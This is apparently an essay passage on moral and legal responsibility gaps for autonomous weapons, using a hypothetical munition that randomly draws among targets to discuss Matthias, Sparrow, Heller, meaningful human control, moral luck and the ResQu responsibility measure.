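Some philosophers argue that autonomous machines can cause harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it well enough. A machine that keeps learning changes the rules it follows, so eventually neither its maker nor its operator can predict and control it well enough. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

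The philosopher Robert Sparrow (not the Sparrow of the 2018 testing study) applied the idea to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argued that it would be unfair to blame programmers who had warned that a weapon may attack the wrong target. Commanders accept that risk, but blaming them seems less fair the more the weapon chooses for itself. Nobody can meaningfully punish the machine. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it, and concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

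The argument is strongest when everyone has behaved well. In such a case, the designer disclosed the odds, the tester measured them accurately, the officials set conditions and the commander obeyed them, but the truck driver still died. The driver's family can learn why the chance was 5.5%, but they cannot find anyone who decided to kill the driver. Each person accepted part of a risk, and these decisions do not add up to a decision to attack C.

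One reply is that people are responsible for the decision to deploy. Although nobody chose C, several people chose to expose truck drivers to a 5.5% chance of attack, and they can answer for that. This reply works well for the munition because its odds are known. Kwik and Van Engers (2021), in *Algorithmic fog of war*, note that randomising a weapon's behaviour to frustrate an enemy adds another source of unpredictability. But the munition's designers added the random draw deliberately and can calculate its probabilities, so Matthias's premise does not hold. His premise is more plausible for a weapon whose odds change as it learns.

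Heller replies that a responsibility gap is an argument against autonomous weapons only if it is larger than the gap that already exists with human soldiers. A soldier who honestly mistakes an ambulance for a tank commits no war crime, even if the mistake was grossly negligent. A bomber crew also commits no war crime if unexpected wind carries its bombs into a civilian area. Heller also thinks the large number of people behind a weapon can make it easier to find someone responsible. If a weapon confuses police with soldiers, a programmer may have known about the problem even if the officer who activated the weapon did not. And an operator who keeps using a weapon after it has acted unpredictably can hardly claim to be unaware of the risk.

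Heller's comparison is convincing for misidentification but less so for the draw. Suppose a human gunner rolls a die to choose among A, B and C, gets C and fires at it. The gunner knows that C is a civilian truck and intends to hit it, so this is a deliberate attack on a civilian object. With the munition, the draw comes after the last human act, and the commander never forms an intention to hit C. Automating the same procedure could therefore turn a clear crime into risk-taking that the ICC does not punish. This gap is real, but it comes from the court's treatment of recklessness and from a poor design choice, and removing civilian objects from the draw would mostly close it.

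### Assigning duties beforehand

People can also decide who answers for what before anything goes wrong. Much of the debate concerns "meaningful human control", a phrase that many governments and campaigners use without agreeing on its meaning. Miller, in *Command Responsibility*, defines it as the control a commander needs in order to exercise responsible command. The commander must be able to understand the weapon's capabilities and limitations and explain them to the troops, restrict at least where and for how long it operates, and investigate when it does something unexpected.

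For the munition, Miller's test would require the developer to tell commanders about the draw and to record it. It would not by itself exclude C, because a commander could understand the 5.5%, set a tight time limit and still launch. The test therefore depends on the commander's willingness to refuse.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more demanding standard in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and its actions must be traceable to at least one person who understands what it can do and accepts responsibility for it. A draw between A and B on the salt flat could meet both conditions. A draw that includes C fails the first, because the truck's civilian status is a decisive reason not to attack it, and the software only makes it less likely to be selected.

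Heller would replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification", which shifts attention from control during an attack to approval before it. This suits a random draw because the important choice is which options to leave in the admissible set. One person should sign for that choice and have the authority to refuse it, since a signature from someone who cannot change the design would only give others someone to blame.

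### Two commanders and one bad draw

Suppose two commanders read the same report and each launch one munition at an identical scene. One munition draws the random number 0.207 and attacks A, while the other draws 0.961 and attacks C. The second commander does not obviously deserve more blame, since the only difference between the two cases is the number drawn.

Philosophers call this problem moral luck, after a 1976 exchange between Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel. Nagel's examples include a truck driver who has neglected to check the brakes. If a child runs into the road and the driver cannot stop, people blame the driver far more than if the road had been empty. Yet they also believe that nobody deserves blame for what is beyond their control. Nagel thought both attitudes were deeply rooted and did not offer a way to reconcile them.

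A common explanation is that bad results are evidence of worse conduct, because drivers who hit children were probably more careless than those who did not. The munition's records can rule this out by showing that both commanders accepted the same odds. Michael Zimmerman suggests instead that the unlucky person is responsible for more things but is no more to blame. Williams emphasised agent-regret, his term for what even a faultless driver who kills a child should feel and a bystander need not. The driver may also feel bound to make amends.

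Equal blame seems the better view here, because the commanders made the same decision for the same reasons. The second commander still has duties that the first does not, such as reporting the death and helping the driver's family get compensation.

Treaties differ on whether an unlawful attack must cause casualties to be a war crime. SIPRI explains that Additional Protocol I requires the attack to kill or injure civilians, while the Rome Statute's crime of directing an attack at civilians or civilian objects does not require a casualty. Firing a missile at C and missing could therefore be a war crime under the Rome Statute but not under Additional Protocol I. Neither treaty makes it a completed crime to launch a munition that might have selected C but attacked A.

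David Lewis argued in *The Punishment that Leaves Something to Chance* (1989) that punishing successful crimes more than failed attempts amounts to a lottery, in which equally guilty people run the same risk of a heavier sentence. For the two commanders, the lottery would be literal, because the random number that led to the driver's death would also determine the punishment. In practice, a force that reviews launches only after an attack on C will also overlook 94.5% of the decisions to take this risk, so it should review every decision to launch, whichever target is drawn.

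### Measuring the human share

Engineers have tried to measure how much a person contributes to what a partly automated system does. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, use entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits:

*H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log₂ *p*(*z*)

*Z* is the system's final action, such as attacking or holding fire. The human share is the uncertainty about *Z* that remains once the automation's information and choices, *Y*, are known, divided by the total uncertainty about *Z*:

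Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

If the automation's output completely determines the action, the share is 0. If the action is independent of the automation, the share is 1.

Suppose an operator must approve every attack. The software labels 30% of objects as targets. The operator attacks 90% of those and 5% of the rest, so the system attacks 30.5% of all objects, and the uncertainty in the attack decision, *H*(*Z*), is 0.887 bits. Once the label is known, the remaining uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.469 + 0.7 × 0.286, or 0.341 bits. The operator's share of the uncertainty is 0.341/0.887, or about 38%. If the operator instead follows the label 99% of the time, the share falls to 9%, even though the operator still approves every attack.

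Douer and Meyer modelled an operator who optimally combines the software's label with independent information. When the software was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, the operator's share of responsibility fell below 20%. They conclude that a rule requiring a human in the loop can be misleading, and warn that operators may take the legal and moral blame for results they barely influenced.

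The measure has serious limits. The basic version assumes a stable system and ignores time pressure, and the weapon example also assumes an operator who knows how good the software is. The measure averages over many decisions, so it cannot determine who is to blame for one attack on C. It also measures influence rather than good judgement, so an operator who ignored the software and approved attacks by tossing a coin would score 100%.

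A random draw causes a further problem, because the model assumes that the software's inputs and algorithm fix its choice. Suppose the munition draws evenly between A and B with no operator involved. If an analyst includes the scores in *Y* but not the result of the draw, one bit of uncertainty remains, and the formula attributes all of it to the human. Including the result reduces the human share to zero, but the formula still assigns no responsibility to the person who set the temperature.

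The two researchers later tested the model in two laboratory experiments, reported in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2021). Its predictions correlated strongly with participants' actual influence and with how responsible they felt. The main exception was that people who were poor at the task relied too little on a much better system, and so took on more responsibility than they should have under the model. The experiments measured people's sense of their own responsibility, which may differ from the blame that a court or a victim's family would assign them.

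### Records for an inquiry

An inquiry would start with the munition's decision record, which can show whether the draw worked as designed. It would then need to establish who knew the odds and when. The useful documents are the test report, the legal review and its conditions, the signed approval, the history of changes to the temperature, and the manual and briefing the commander received. SIPRI notes that using a weapon outside the circumstances its legal review authorised can help prove intent or knowledge. Dates matter because a report that reached headquarters a week after the attack cannot show what the commander knew at launch.

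Investigators also need records of the engagements in which nothing went wrong. One attack on a truck in 20 launches suggests a very different weapon from one in 2,000. At the known odds, 20 launches have a 30% chance of including two or more attacks on C, so that result alone would not show that the munition had developed a fault.

SIPRI reports criticism that armed forces often treat each incident separately and so miss systematic problems. They may also keep poor records and trust military sources over civilian ones. Separate inquiries are especially misleading with a random draw. Investigators could correctly find in each case that the munition worked as designed and that an attack on C was unlikely, but no single inquiry would show them that the force was killing a truck driver about once in every 18 engagements.
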